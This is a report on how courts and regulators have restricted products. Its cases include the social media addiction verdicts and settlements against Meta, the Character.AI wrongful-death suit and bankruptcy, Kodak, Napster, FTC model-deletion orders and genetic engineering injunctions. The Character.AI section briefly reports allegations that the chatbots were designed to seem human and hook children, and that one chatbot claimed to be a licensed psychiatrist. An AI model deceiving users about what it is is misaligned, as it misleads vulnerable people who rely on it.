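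So plaintiffs sued over features that the companies had built themselves. These include autoplay for videos, constant notifications, public counts of "likes" and infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user reaches the bottom of the screen. Their lawyers argue that, as with a badly designed machine, a company that designed these features carelessly or failed to warn about them should pay for the harm, regardless of what the posts said.

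A Los Angeles jury accepted this argument in the case of a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram when she was young. TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million, of which Meta owed 70 percent, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages.

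Judge Carolyn Kuhl had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content. In June she refused to overturn their verdict, finding that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (The American Bazaar, 2026). Meta replied that the plaintiffs were trying to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. Both companies have appealed (Fortune, 2026).

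Meta's objection has some force. An endless feed of dull posts would not hook anyone, so it is hard to say how much harm a feature does apart from the content it delivers. If the appeals court decides that design and content cannot be separated, many of the other suits could fail too.

Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta and Google, but thousands of similar suits were pending. The companies have mostly avoided further verdicts in Los Angeles. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that they settled the next test cases shortly before trial, except that one plaintiff dropped the remaining claims against Meta without a settlement. Settling also kept their chief executives from testifying and internal documents out of the public record.

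### New Mexico's public nuisance case

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about safety while its platforms helped adults sexually exploit children. In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the total was $375 million, according to PPC Land.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled, without a jury, that Facebook and Instagram were also a public nuisance. He compared them to factories and the harm to children to pollution. Meta had introduced the comparison, hoping to limit what the court could order, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The comparison hurt Meta's case because a factory can be liable for polluting a river even if other factories pollute it too. On 6 August Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million for abatement, including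 $420 million for treatment.

He also ordered changes to the apps, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a ban on messages to children from adults they aren't connected to (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The order applies only to children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes. Meta said it would appeal.

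The state had also asked Biedscheid to make Meta remove infinite scroll and autoplay, but he refused. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, quotes two reasons. Meta's competitors use the same features, so an order against Meta alone might damage its business unreasonably. Such an order would also directly affect how Meta presents content, which might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. Biedscheid thought legislators or regulators should deal with features common across the industry.

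His ruling shows a weakness in the design argument. The argument had helped plaintiffs win money, but he would not order Meta to change the features that critics blame most, even though he agreed that the platforms were harming children.

In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about privacy. The state had asked for more, arguing that Meta would change only if the sum affected its share price, but its shares were trading 2 percent higher just after the announcement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion* (2026). Investors may have expected the award to shrink on appeal. Meta complained that the ruling made it "all but impossible" to do business in New Mexico. If a company ever left a state for that reason, financial penalties would have ended its business there without a judge ordering it to stop.

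### Meta's settlement with the states

On 18 August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland, a test case for a larger group of states. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had given a false impression of safety. Meta settled eight days after the trial began, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, and did not admit wrongdoing. The law firm Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day for the 29 states in the federal case.

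Meta could pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years under the multistate agreement. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) says the agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. News reports give the total as either $17.1 billion or about $18 billion, and AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gets the higher figure by adding the two agreements. New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida is still suing.

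The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms for users under 18:

- Meta must limit them to two hours a day and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction.
- It must silence notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours.
- It must hide the number of likes and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
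- It must let them choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.
- It must check ages more reliably and remove children under 13.

Most of these rules depend on the age checks, because a 15-year-old who passes for an adult avoids the rules. Meta has a year to build a system that can distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. Privacy advocates worry that Meta will have to collect more data about everyone to do so.

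Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who will examine the company's data and question its staff. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the auditor's recommendations are not binding, although Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness. The public will see only summaries of the audits. But the courts can enforce the agreement itself, and most of its obligations last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

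Meta can keep infinite scroll, and teenagers will still get the personalised feed and autoplay unless they turn them off. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) argues that few will do so, since people tend to keep default settings. The head of Instagram had testified that the company struggled to get teenagers to use its "Take a Break" feature. Béjar compared the daily limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes.

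Meta's advertising business is also intact. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) points out that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and so profits from holding young people's attention. The time limits do restrict how much of that attention Meta can sell, at least where parents leave them in place. Adults can use the apps as before.

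Other critics thought the states had obtained too much. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers believed the terms would violate the Constitution if a legislature or court imposed them. The advertising limits in the tobacco settlement had raised the same issue. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that Congress and agencies normally write the rules for an industry, with safeguards that a private negotiation lacks (WXXI News, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, 2026).

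### The clause about competitors

Meta must pay about $12.2 billion whatever happens. It owes the rest, just under 30 percent of the total, only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and pay comparable sums. In that case, Meta's restrictions also tighten to a daily limit of one hour and a night-time block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The clause responds to the problem that stopped Biedscheid, which is that limits on one company may only move teenagers to another. Those who run out of time on Instagram can open TikTok. The tobacco settlement also brought in smaller competitors, but Meta has gone further by giving the states a financial incentive of roughly $5 billion to pursue its rivals.

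Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty and says she found no precedent for it. She also describes a similar clause in TikTok's settlement with Alabama a month later, under which TikTok pays the state $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company. Such clauses could spread protections quickly, but they also give state officials a financial interest in settling on terms that a defendant helped write.

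### Was this a "Big Tobacco moment"?

The K.G.M. plaintiff's lawyers and many journalists used the phrase. The cases do resemble the tobacco litigation in several ways. Individual plaintiffs sued first, then states with the resources for a long trial joined in, and internal documents helped them argue that the company had known about the harm. Meta's agreement is the largest state consumer protection settlement outside tobacco. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, took it as proof that the threat of paying large sums works.

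The financial pressure was much weaker, though. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the states had valued their case at $193 billion and Meta had put its potential liability at up to $1.4 trillion. Meta's shares closed about 1 percent higher on the day it settled. The tobacco companies also had to release millions of internal documents. Meta accepted no comparable duty, although the trials had already made thousands of its documents public.

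Mondaq also argues that the comparison fails because Meta can keep its core product unchanged. This is a weak argument, because the tobacco companies kept theirs too. The 1998 settlement changed how they advertised cigarettes, not what was in them. Meta's limits on use are stricter in one way, since no cigarette company had to restrict when its customers smoked.

A better reason for doubt is that the tobacco settlement reduced smoking largely by raising the price of cigarettes. Instagram is free, so any fall in use will have to come from the time limits and the publicity.

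The science is also less settled than it was for cigarettes. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features do the most harm. She expects the evidence against each feature to look weaker than the evidence against the combination, which makes it hard for a judge to choose one feature to ban.

### The Garcia case against Character.AI

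Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court. She told a Senate committee in 2025 that the company had designed the chatbots "to seem human, to gain trust" and to keep children engaged (Garcia (2025)).

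A chatbot's maker cannot blame other people's posts as easily as a social network can, because its own model writes the replies. Character.AI relied instead on the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that Garcia could bring product liability claims over defects in the app, such as inadequate age checks, rather than over the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also declined to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech at that early stage.

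The ruling let Garcia try to prove that the app was defective and had caused her son's death, without deciding whether either was true. Character.AI asked to appeal immediately, arguing that its users have a right to receive information from AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). In early 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's, so no jury decided her claims. Product claims like hers can lead to compensation or a safer app, while some state suits seek to stop new AI models.

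Character.AI had by then restricted its service for minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers, and the company mentioned questions from regulators. The restriction was a partial reversal, because minors lost the feature at the centre of the suits but could still use others. Kentucky's attorney general sued anyway in January 2026, complaining that children could still use a feature called Stories. Pennsylvania sued in May, after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

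### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company's finances suggest that operating costs contributed more to the bankruptcy than the families' lawsuits did. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly because computing power and AI specialists were expensive (Mint, *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

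The company's difficulties also began before the suits. Google had licensed its technology and rehired its founders in the summer of 2024, months before Garcia went to court. The litigation probably added legal bills and made investors wary of claims whose size nobody could estimate, and the restrictions on minors may have driven away some paying users. The lawsuits most likely hastened a failure that was coming anyway. Johns-Manville, by contrast, was solvent on paper when asbestos claims drove it into bankruptcy.

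Bankruptcy has not shut down the chatbots either. In December a new company called Smirks and Pangs won an auction for Character.AI's app, brand and AI models. Its bid was worth about $32 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that $24.7 million of this was cash, which equals roughly three months of Character.AI's losses. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer will receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18.

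A coalition of states objected to the sale because those histories include conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) says the states want the court to exclude the most sensitive data and impose privacy conditions, which would allow the service to continue. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December the attorneys general asked for another week (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026).

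## Court orders against single products: Kodak's instant cameras and Napster

Courts have occasionally ordered a company to stop supplying a product that millions of people used. Kodak gave up instant photography in January 1986 because a judge had found that Kodak infringed Polaroid's patents. Napster, a free service for swapping music, went offline in July 2001 after record companies sued it for copyright infringement. In both cases the plaintiffs owned rights that the defendants were violating, which made an injunction much easier to get, and nobody claimed that the product was dangerous.

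### Polaroid against Kodak

Polaroid invented instant photography and had the market to itself for almost 30 years. Its SX-70 camera of 1972 ejected a print that developed in the user's hand. Kodak began selling its own instant cameras in April 1976, and Polaroid sued six days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Forces Kodak to Quit Instant Camera Field*.

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, and its numbered claims define what the inventor owns. In *Polaroid Corp. v. Eastman Kodak Co.* (1985), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts had to compare Kodak's products with Polaroid's claims one at a time. One patent dealt with light that leaked along the film and fogged the picture as it left the camera. Polaroid's engineers had added a shield that bent the film on its way out. They had always thought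 that bending would spoil the picture, but it spread the developing fluid more evenly. Kodak argued that its design was different because its cameras bent the film with a spring and at a different angle, but the court rejected that argument.

After a 75-day trial, Judge Rya Zobel ruled in September 1985 that Kodak had infringed seven patents. In October she ordered it to stop infringing five of them from 9 January 1986, naming its film and two camera models. The other two patents had expired, since American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant. The last of the five was due to expire in 1991, so the injunction could not have kept Kodak out of instant photography permanently.

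Kodak asked for a delay while it appealed. *The Hammer Falls Harder*, a chapter of a history by Fierstein, one of Polaroid's trial lawyers, reports that Zobel called Kodak's arguments about hardship "seductive" and acknowledged the harm to its customers, but refused. Two days before the deadline, the Federal Circuit left the injunction in place (*Polaroid Corporation v. Eastman Kodak Company*, 1986), and a Supreme Court justice turned Kodak down the next day. Kodak could have mothballed its production lines until the appeal was over, but decided this would cost too much. It stopped production, recalled unsold stock and moved 800 workers to other jobs. Later that year, Markey (1986) upheld the findings against Kodak in *Polaroid Corporation v. Eastman Kodak Company*.

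Kodak had sold 16.5 million instant cameras. Polaroid's film did not fit them and Kodak could no longer make its own, so the cameras became useless once the remaining film ran out. Kodak first offered each owner a different camera, $50 in rebates or one Kodak share, then worth about $49. Owners brought a class action, and in 1988 Kodak mailed 3.48 million cheques to settle it. The Los Angeles Times (1988) put the cost at more than $106 million in cash and $89 million in certificates.

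Polaroid also asked for $12 billion in damages, which included the tripling that the law allows for deliberate infringement. Kodak put Polaroid's loss at $343 million. In October 1990 another judge awarded Polaroid $909 million in lost profits, royalties and interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Polaroid Wins $909 Million From Kodak* (1990). After a correction to the award and more interest, Kodak paid $925 million in 1991.

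Kodak had fairly little reason to resist. Instant photography brought in less than 3 percent of its sales in 1984, and the market was shrinking. Fierstein reports that Polaroid and Kodak together sold 8.2 million instant cameras in 1978 and 3.1 million in 1984. The injunction applied only in the United States, yet Kodak left the business elsewhere too, as The Press' *Kodak to give new products for old* (1986) reported in New Zealand. The case is therefore weak evidence that a court can make a company give up a product it badly wants to keep. The injunction also didn't take instant photography off the market, because Polaroid stayed in the business.

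### The order against Napster

Napster's users kept songs on their own computers, not on the company's servers. Napster's software sent the file names to those servers, which combined them into a searchable index. A user who found a song in the index copied it directly from another user's computer. Without the index, users could not find one another's files.

A&M Records and seventeen other record companies sued Napster in December 1999. They presented evidence that up to 87 percent of the files on the service might be under copyright and that they might own or administer more than 70 percent. On 26 July 2000 Chief Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the companies' music without permission. In her written opinion, Patel (2000) placed the case at "the boundary between sharing and theft". An appeals court suspended the order within days.

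In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit agreed that the record companies would probably win but found the injunction too broad. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that customers' ability to infringe copyright with Sony's video recorder was not enough to make Sony liable, and the appeals judges reasoned that they could not ban a computer network simply because people could use it for piracy. But Napster had learned of specific pirated files and could have removed them from its index, and the judges thought Patel could order it to do so. Napster proposed paying a compulsory royalty instead, but the judges refused because that would give it an "easy out".

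The appeals court applied the lenient test for irreparable harm that the Supreme Court later rejected in *Winter*. The plaintiffs had a strong case on copyright, so they might well have won under the stricter test too.

Patel issued a narrower order in March 2001. The record companies had to give Napster the artist, the title and at least one file name for each work, and Napster had to block every file containing that work. Users got around the filter by misspelling the names. Napster then built a filter that recognised recordings by their sound, and switched off file transfers at the start of July to install it.

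Judge Patel would not let Napster resume file transfers until it had done everything it could to get infringement "down to zero". Napster said its new filter already caught more than 99 percent of the listed songs, and complained that she had invented a zero-tolerance standard. Beezer (2002), in *A&M Records v. Napster*, replied that the standard covered only works the plaintiffs had listed, and that Napster had to do everything feasible to block those.

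The record companies had earlier assured the appeals court that the injunction would not require Napster to shut down. But a condition that Napster could not meet had the same effect as a ban. The appeals court suspended the shutdown while it considered the case, but Napster never brought the free service back. It went bankrupt in 2002, and another company bought the name for a paid music service.

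### Where Napster's users went

Napster's users had begun to leave before it closed. The research firm Webnoize estimated that they downloaded about 2.8 billion files in February 2001, the service's busiest month, and about 360 million in May, after filtering began. It also estimated that people downloaded about 3 billion files in August through four rival systems, FastTrack, Audiogalaxy, iMesh and Gnutella. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that file sharing recovered fully within months.

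Gnutella had no central index. Each computer passed a search on to several others, which passed it on again. FastTrack, the network behind the program Kazaa, used its users' faster computers as temporary indexes. A judge could order a company to stop distributing such a program, but copies that people had already installed could still connect to one another.

The record companies next sued individual users, about 35,000 of them between 2003 and 2008, and also pursued the makers of the new programs. In 2005 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the software company Grokster, that a distributor is liable if it encourages people to infringe. A federal judge closed LimeWire, a popular Gnutella program, in October 2010. The market research firm NPD found that 9 percent of American internet users were downloading music through file-sharing services in late 2010, down from 16 percent three years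 earlier. Much of that decline came before the LimeWire order, and by then people could buy single songs legally or listen to them free on YouTube. The Napster order alone had not reduced file sharing in this way. The later lawsuits probably helped, but the decline took a decade and also required lawful alternatives.

### Why both companies obeyed and only one technology spread

Kodak and Napster were companies with known owners and offices, so a court could fine them for contempt. An anonymous operator of a pirate site has less to fear. When publishers sued WeLib, an unauthorised online library, they won by default. The judge directed hosting companies and internet providers to disable its domains, according to Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib*.

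The judges were also enforcing a clear legal right. Congress had already decided that owners of patents and copyrights may exclude others, so neither Zobel nor Patel had to decide whether society would be better off without the product. Each defendant also controlled something its whole product depended on, since Kodak made the film and Napster ran the index.

Instant photography was much harder to copy than file sharing. A sheet of instant film has many very thin chemical layers, and only a large manufacturer could develop and produce it. Polaroid could easily sue such a company. Several Japanese camera makers had planned to build cameras for Kodak's film, but most lost interest once Polaroid sued, according to *The Battle Is Joined*, another chapter of Fierstein's book. Fuji sold instant cameras in Japan from 1981, using some Kodak patents at first and taking a licence from Polaroid after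 Kodak lost. The licence kept Fuji out of much of the world, and it entered the American market only in 1998, when the last of Polaroid's patents expired, according to Digital Camera World.

A few programmers could write a replacement for Napster, and the songs were already on millions of computers that the injunction did not cover. Frontier AI has something in common with both products, because training a model requires scarce chips and large data centres but copying an open-weight model does not.

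Customers' alternatives also mattered. Someone with a useless Kodak camera could buy a Polaroid, or a 35-millimetre camera that took better pictures. The number of one-hour photo labs grew from 1,000 to 14,000 during the 1980s, according to the *Epilogue* to the same book. In 2001, Napster's users had no lawful service with a comparable choice of music, and unlawful services were free.

### How eBay v. MercExchange made injunctions harder to get

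IPWatchdog's *Polaroid v. Kodak, Still the Champ* (2015) describes the Kodak case as a turning point after decades in which American courts were wary of patents. By the early 2000s the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, expected judges to grant an injunction to almost any patent owner who won at trial.

The Supreme Court ended that practice in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). A jury found that eBay's fixed-price sales infringed a patent held by MercExchange, a small company with patents on methods of selling goods online. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents, and the Federal Circuit reversed under its usual rule. The Supreme Court unanimously held that both courts were wrong to rely on general rules. To get an injunction, a patent owner who has won must still satisfy a four-factor test much like the one for preliminary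 injunctions, which includes showing that money would be inadequate compensation.

The justices agreed on the test but expected different results from it. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two colleagues, noted that courts had historically granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases. Justice Kennedy, joined by three, worried that firms owning patents mainly to charge fees could use the threat of an injunction to demand far more than their inventions were worth, especially when the invention was a small part of the product. The trial judge refused MercExchange an injunction again in 2007, and eBay bought the patents in a settlement the next year.

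Christopher Seaman, a law professor, found in *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016) that district judges still granted about three-quarters of contested requests, but mostly to patent owners who competed with the infringer. Polaroid would therefore have had a good chance even under the new test, although Zobel would have had to give more attention to the 16 million cameras. Courts have also applied the *eBay* test to copyright cases, and LimeWire lost under it.

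An author or inventor who sues an AI developer may be in a position more like MercExchange's. One book or one patented method is a tiny part of a large model, so a judge could easily decide that payment is enough.

### Orders to delete AI models

The nearest equivalent for AI is an order to delete a model that a company built with data it had no right to use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has obtained several such orders. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up a model instead of its past profits. *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) traces the remedy to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception. The order covered any algorithm derived even partly from that data, according to Mintz (2024), but the company had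 already collapsed.

The FTC first used the remedy against an active business in 2021. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used some customers' pictures to train facial recognition software, which it sold to other companies. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum agreed to delete those photos, the facial data it had taken without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Until then, the FTC had generally let companies keep what they had trained (Weil 2021). One FTC commissioner, in remarks reported by JOLT Digest, contrasted the Everalbum case with those of Facebook and Google, which had paid fines of $5 billion and $170 million but did not have to give up their algorithms.

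In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC accused it of collecting children's health information without parental permission, as The Quint's *Death to Algorithms* reports. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case over its use of facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system had wrongly flagged customers, disproportionately women and people of colour. Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and any models built from them, tell outside companies to do the same, and stop using facial recognition for security for five years.

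The FTC checked compliance mainly through the companies' own statements and reports. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and then had to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so. It also had to keep records and file reports, and the FTC could ask for more. The order did not require an outside expert to search its servers. The Kurbo and Rite Aid orders also relied on sworn statements. A false statement would be a crime, but a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a film factory.

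Deletion did not end Everalbum's business either. The company had closed the Ever app in 2020, renamed itself Paravision and released a new facial recognition model, which it said did not use Ever customers' photos. LexBlog argued that large companies could recover from such an order by collecting new data and rebuilding a model within days or weeks. That was plausible for the small models of 2021. A frontier model costs far more and takes months to train, so deletion would now be a serious penalty. A developer with lawful data could still start again.

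No court is known to have ordered the destruction of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though plaintiffs have asked for it. The New York Times did so in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, relying on a part of the Copyright Act that lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies.

The largest settlement so far let the AI company Anthropic keep its models. Authors had sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. The court held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent, but that downloading and keeping the pirated copies was not. In July 2026 a judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement, which covers about 482,000 works, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). WOWO's *Federal Judge Approves Historic $1.5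 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* reports that Anthropic must destroy the pirated book files. Veltman (2026) points out in *What are the implications of a landmark court ruling on AI use* that AI companies can go on training with books they buy.

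## Moratoria and injunctions on genetic engineering

Genetic engineering is the direct alteration of an organism's DNA. Unlike the companies that sued Kodak and Napster, its opponents usually had no patents or copyrights to enforce, so they needed other ways to stop it. The field dates from 1973, when the California scientists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer spliced foreign genes into bacteria. Since then, scientists have postponed some of their own experiments, judges have blocked particular organisms, and dozens of countries have banned creating gene-edited children. Genetic engineering as a whole never stopped, and drug companies and farmers now use it routinely.

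### The scientists' own moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it.

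In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk. Riskier work would need a more tightly sealed laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. They thought a few experiments were still too dangerous to do. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda.

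The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) recounts that the guidelines banned five categories of experiment, including any release of modified organisms outdoors. They first applied to research that NIH funded. A 1978 revision extended them to all genetic engineering research at any institution that received NIH money for such research, and let the NIH director waive the bans case by case. Private companies generally complied voluntarily.

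NIH relaxed most of the laboratory rules over the next few years, as experience and experiments suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. In one test, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria and gave them to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

While the strict rules lasted, they constrained ambitious scientists. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. A Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its materials to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England to find strict enough containment, as Stephen Hall describes in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). The new company Genentech built the gene from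 synthetic DNA, which the rules treated more leniently, and made human insulin in bacteria in 1978. The insulin went on sale to patients a few years later.

The moratorium achieved its aims, but they were modest. It covered a narrow set of experiments for less than a year, in a small, mostly publicly funded field. The scientists whose work it delayed also designed the rules for resuming. Berg doubted that others could easily repeat it. In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), he advised scientists at public institutions to settle such questions with the public early, warning that it is too late once company scientists dominate a field.

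### The injunction against frost-resistant bacteria

Some bacteria on leaves help frost to form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos at Berkeley removed the responsible gene from such bacteria and proposed to spray the altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans, hoping they would crowd out the natural kind. Nobody had knowingly released a genetically engineered organism before. NIH's advisory committee first supported the plan by only 7 votes to 5. After the scientists cut the number of test sites from six to one, the committee approved the plan 19–0, and the NIH director agreed in June 1983.

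Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, sued that September with his Foundation on Economic Trends and several allies. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the law at issue in the sonar case, *Winter*. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Judge John Sirica agreed that NIH had probably broken the law. According to the summary of his ruling in ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), NIH had changed its rules to allow releases, begun approving them ad hoc and approved this one, all without the required review. In May 1984, days before the test was due, Sirica blocked both the test and NIH approval of any other release.

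The following year the appeals court kept the first part of the order and struck out the second. NIH had identified the spread of modified organisms as a possible hazard in its 1976 impact statement. The only sign that the agency had considered this hazard for the test was one sentence in the committee's minutes, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. It mentioned that wind or insects might carry some bacteria away, but not what the bacteria would do where they landed. The university pointed out that similar bacteria exist in nature. The judges replied that the university itself had said at the hearing that the natural bacteria were probably less stable and less competitive than the engineered ones.

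The judges overturned the broader ban because they were not convinced that the law required a single impact statement for all releases. They said it might be enough for NIH to examine each experiment properly, but warned that NIH would face further injunctions if it did not.

NEPA binds only federal agencies, but the order still affected the university, which took NIH money and so could not lawfully run the test without a valid NIH approval. Sirica had declined to extend his order to private experiments that companies submitted to NIH voluntarily.

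The D.C. Circuit also treated the lack of a proper review as an irreparable injury in itself, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that the bacteria were likely to do damage. Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that Rifkin's group had ignored NIH's invitation to comment and then delayed a "vital experiment". He thought it would be a national catastrophe if such lawsuits crippled the field.

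By the time the bacteria went outdoors, the EPA had taken over approving such tests because it regulates pesticides. Rifkin's foundation challenged a permit the EPA gave the company Advanced Genetic Sciences, but a federal judge upheld the permit in March 1986, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The EPA then suspended the permit after learning that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its headquarters. In April 1987 the company sprayed a strawberry patch in Brentwood, California, although vandals had pulled up many of the plants. Lindow's potato test began five days later, almost three years after its original date.

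The tests showed no sign of the ecological damage opponents had feared. Even so, the company never sold the bacteria. Approval would have been expensive, and growers could later buy a naturally occurring bacterium that also reduces frost damage. The injunction had delayed the research by up to three years, but regulatory costs and a limited market probably did more to keep the product off farms.

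### Modified alfalfa at the Supreme Court

Alfalfa is a major American crop, grown mainly to feed cattle. Monsanto and a partner engineered a variety that survives the weedkiller Roundup. In June 2005 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a branch of the Agriculture Department, deregulated it. Conventional growers and the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, sued because they feared that bees would carry pollen from the modified crop into conventional fields.

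According to APHIS, a federal judge in California ruled in February 2007 that the approval might have significant environmental effects and needed a full impact statement. He cancelled the approval, banned nearly all new planting and barred the agency from permitting even limited planting until it had finished the statement. Farmers who had already sown the variety could keep harvesting it.

Monsanto appealed against the scope of the order. ELR's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) notes that neither the company nor the government disputed that APHIS had broken the law. The Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that the judge had gone too far. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), Justice Alito applied the same four-factor test as in *eBay* and held that the plaintiffs had not met it. He called an injunction a "drastic and extraordinary remedy", as quoted in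 JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down injunction against genetically modified seed* (2010). He saw no need for one if cancelling the approval was enough to protect the growers. The judge had no good reason to bar APHIS in advance from allowing, for instance, a small planting far from any conventional alfalfa.

After *Winter* and this decision, plaintiffs can no longer count on an injunction just because an agency skipped its environmental review. They have to show that harm is likely and that a milder remedy would not be enough. Rifkin's group did not have to meet that standard in 1985.

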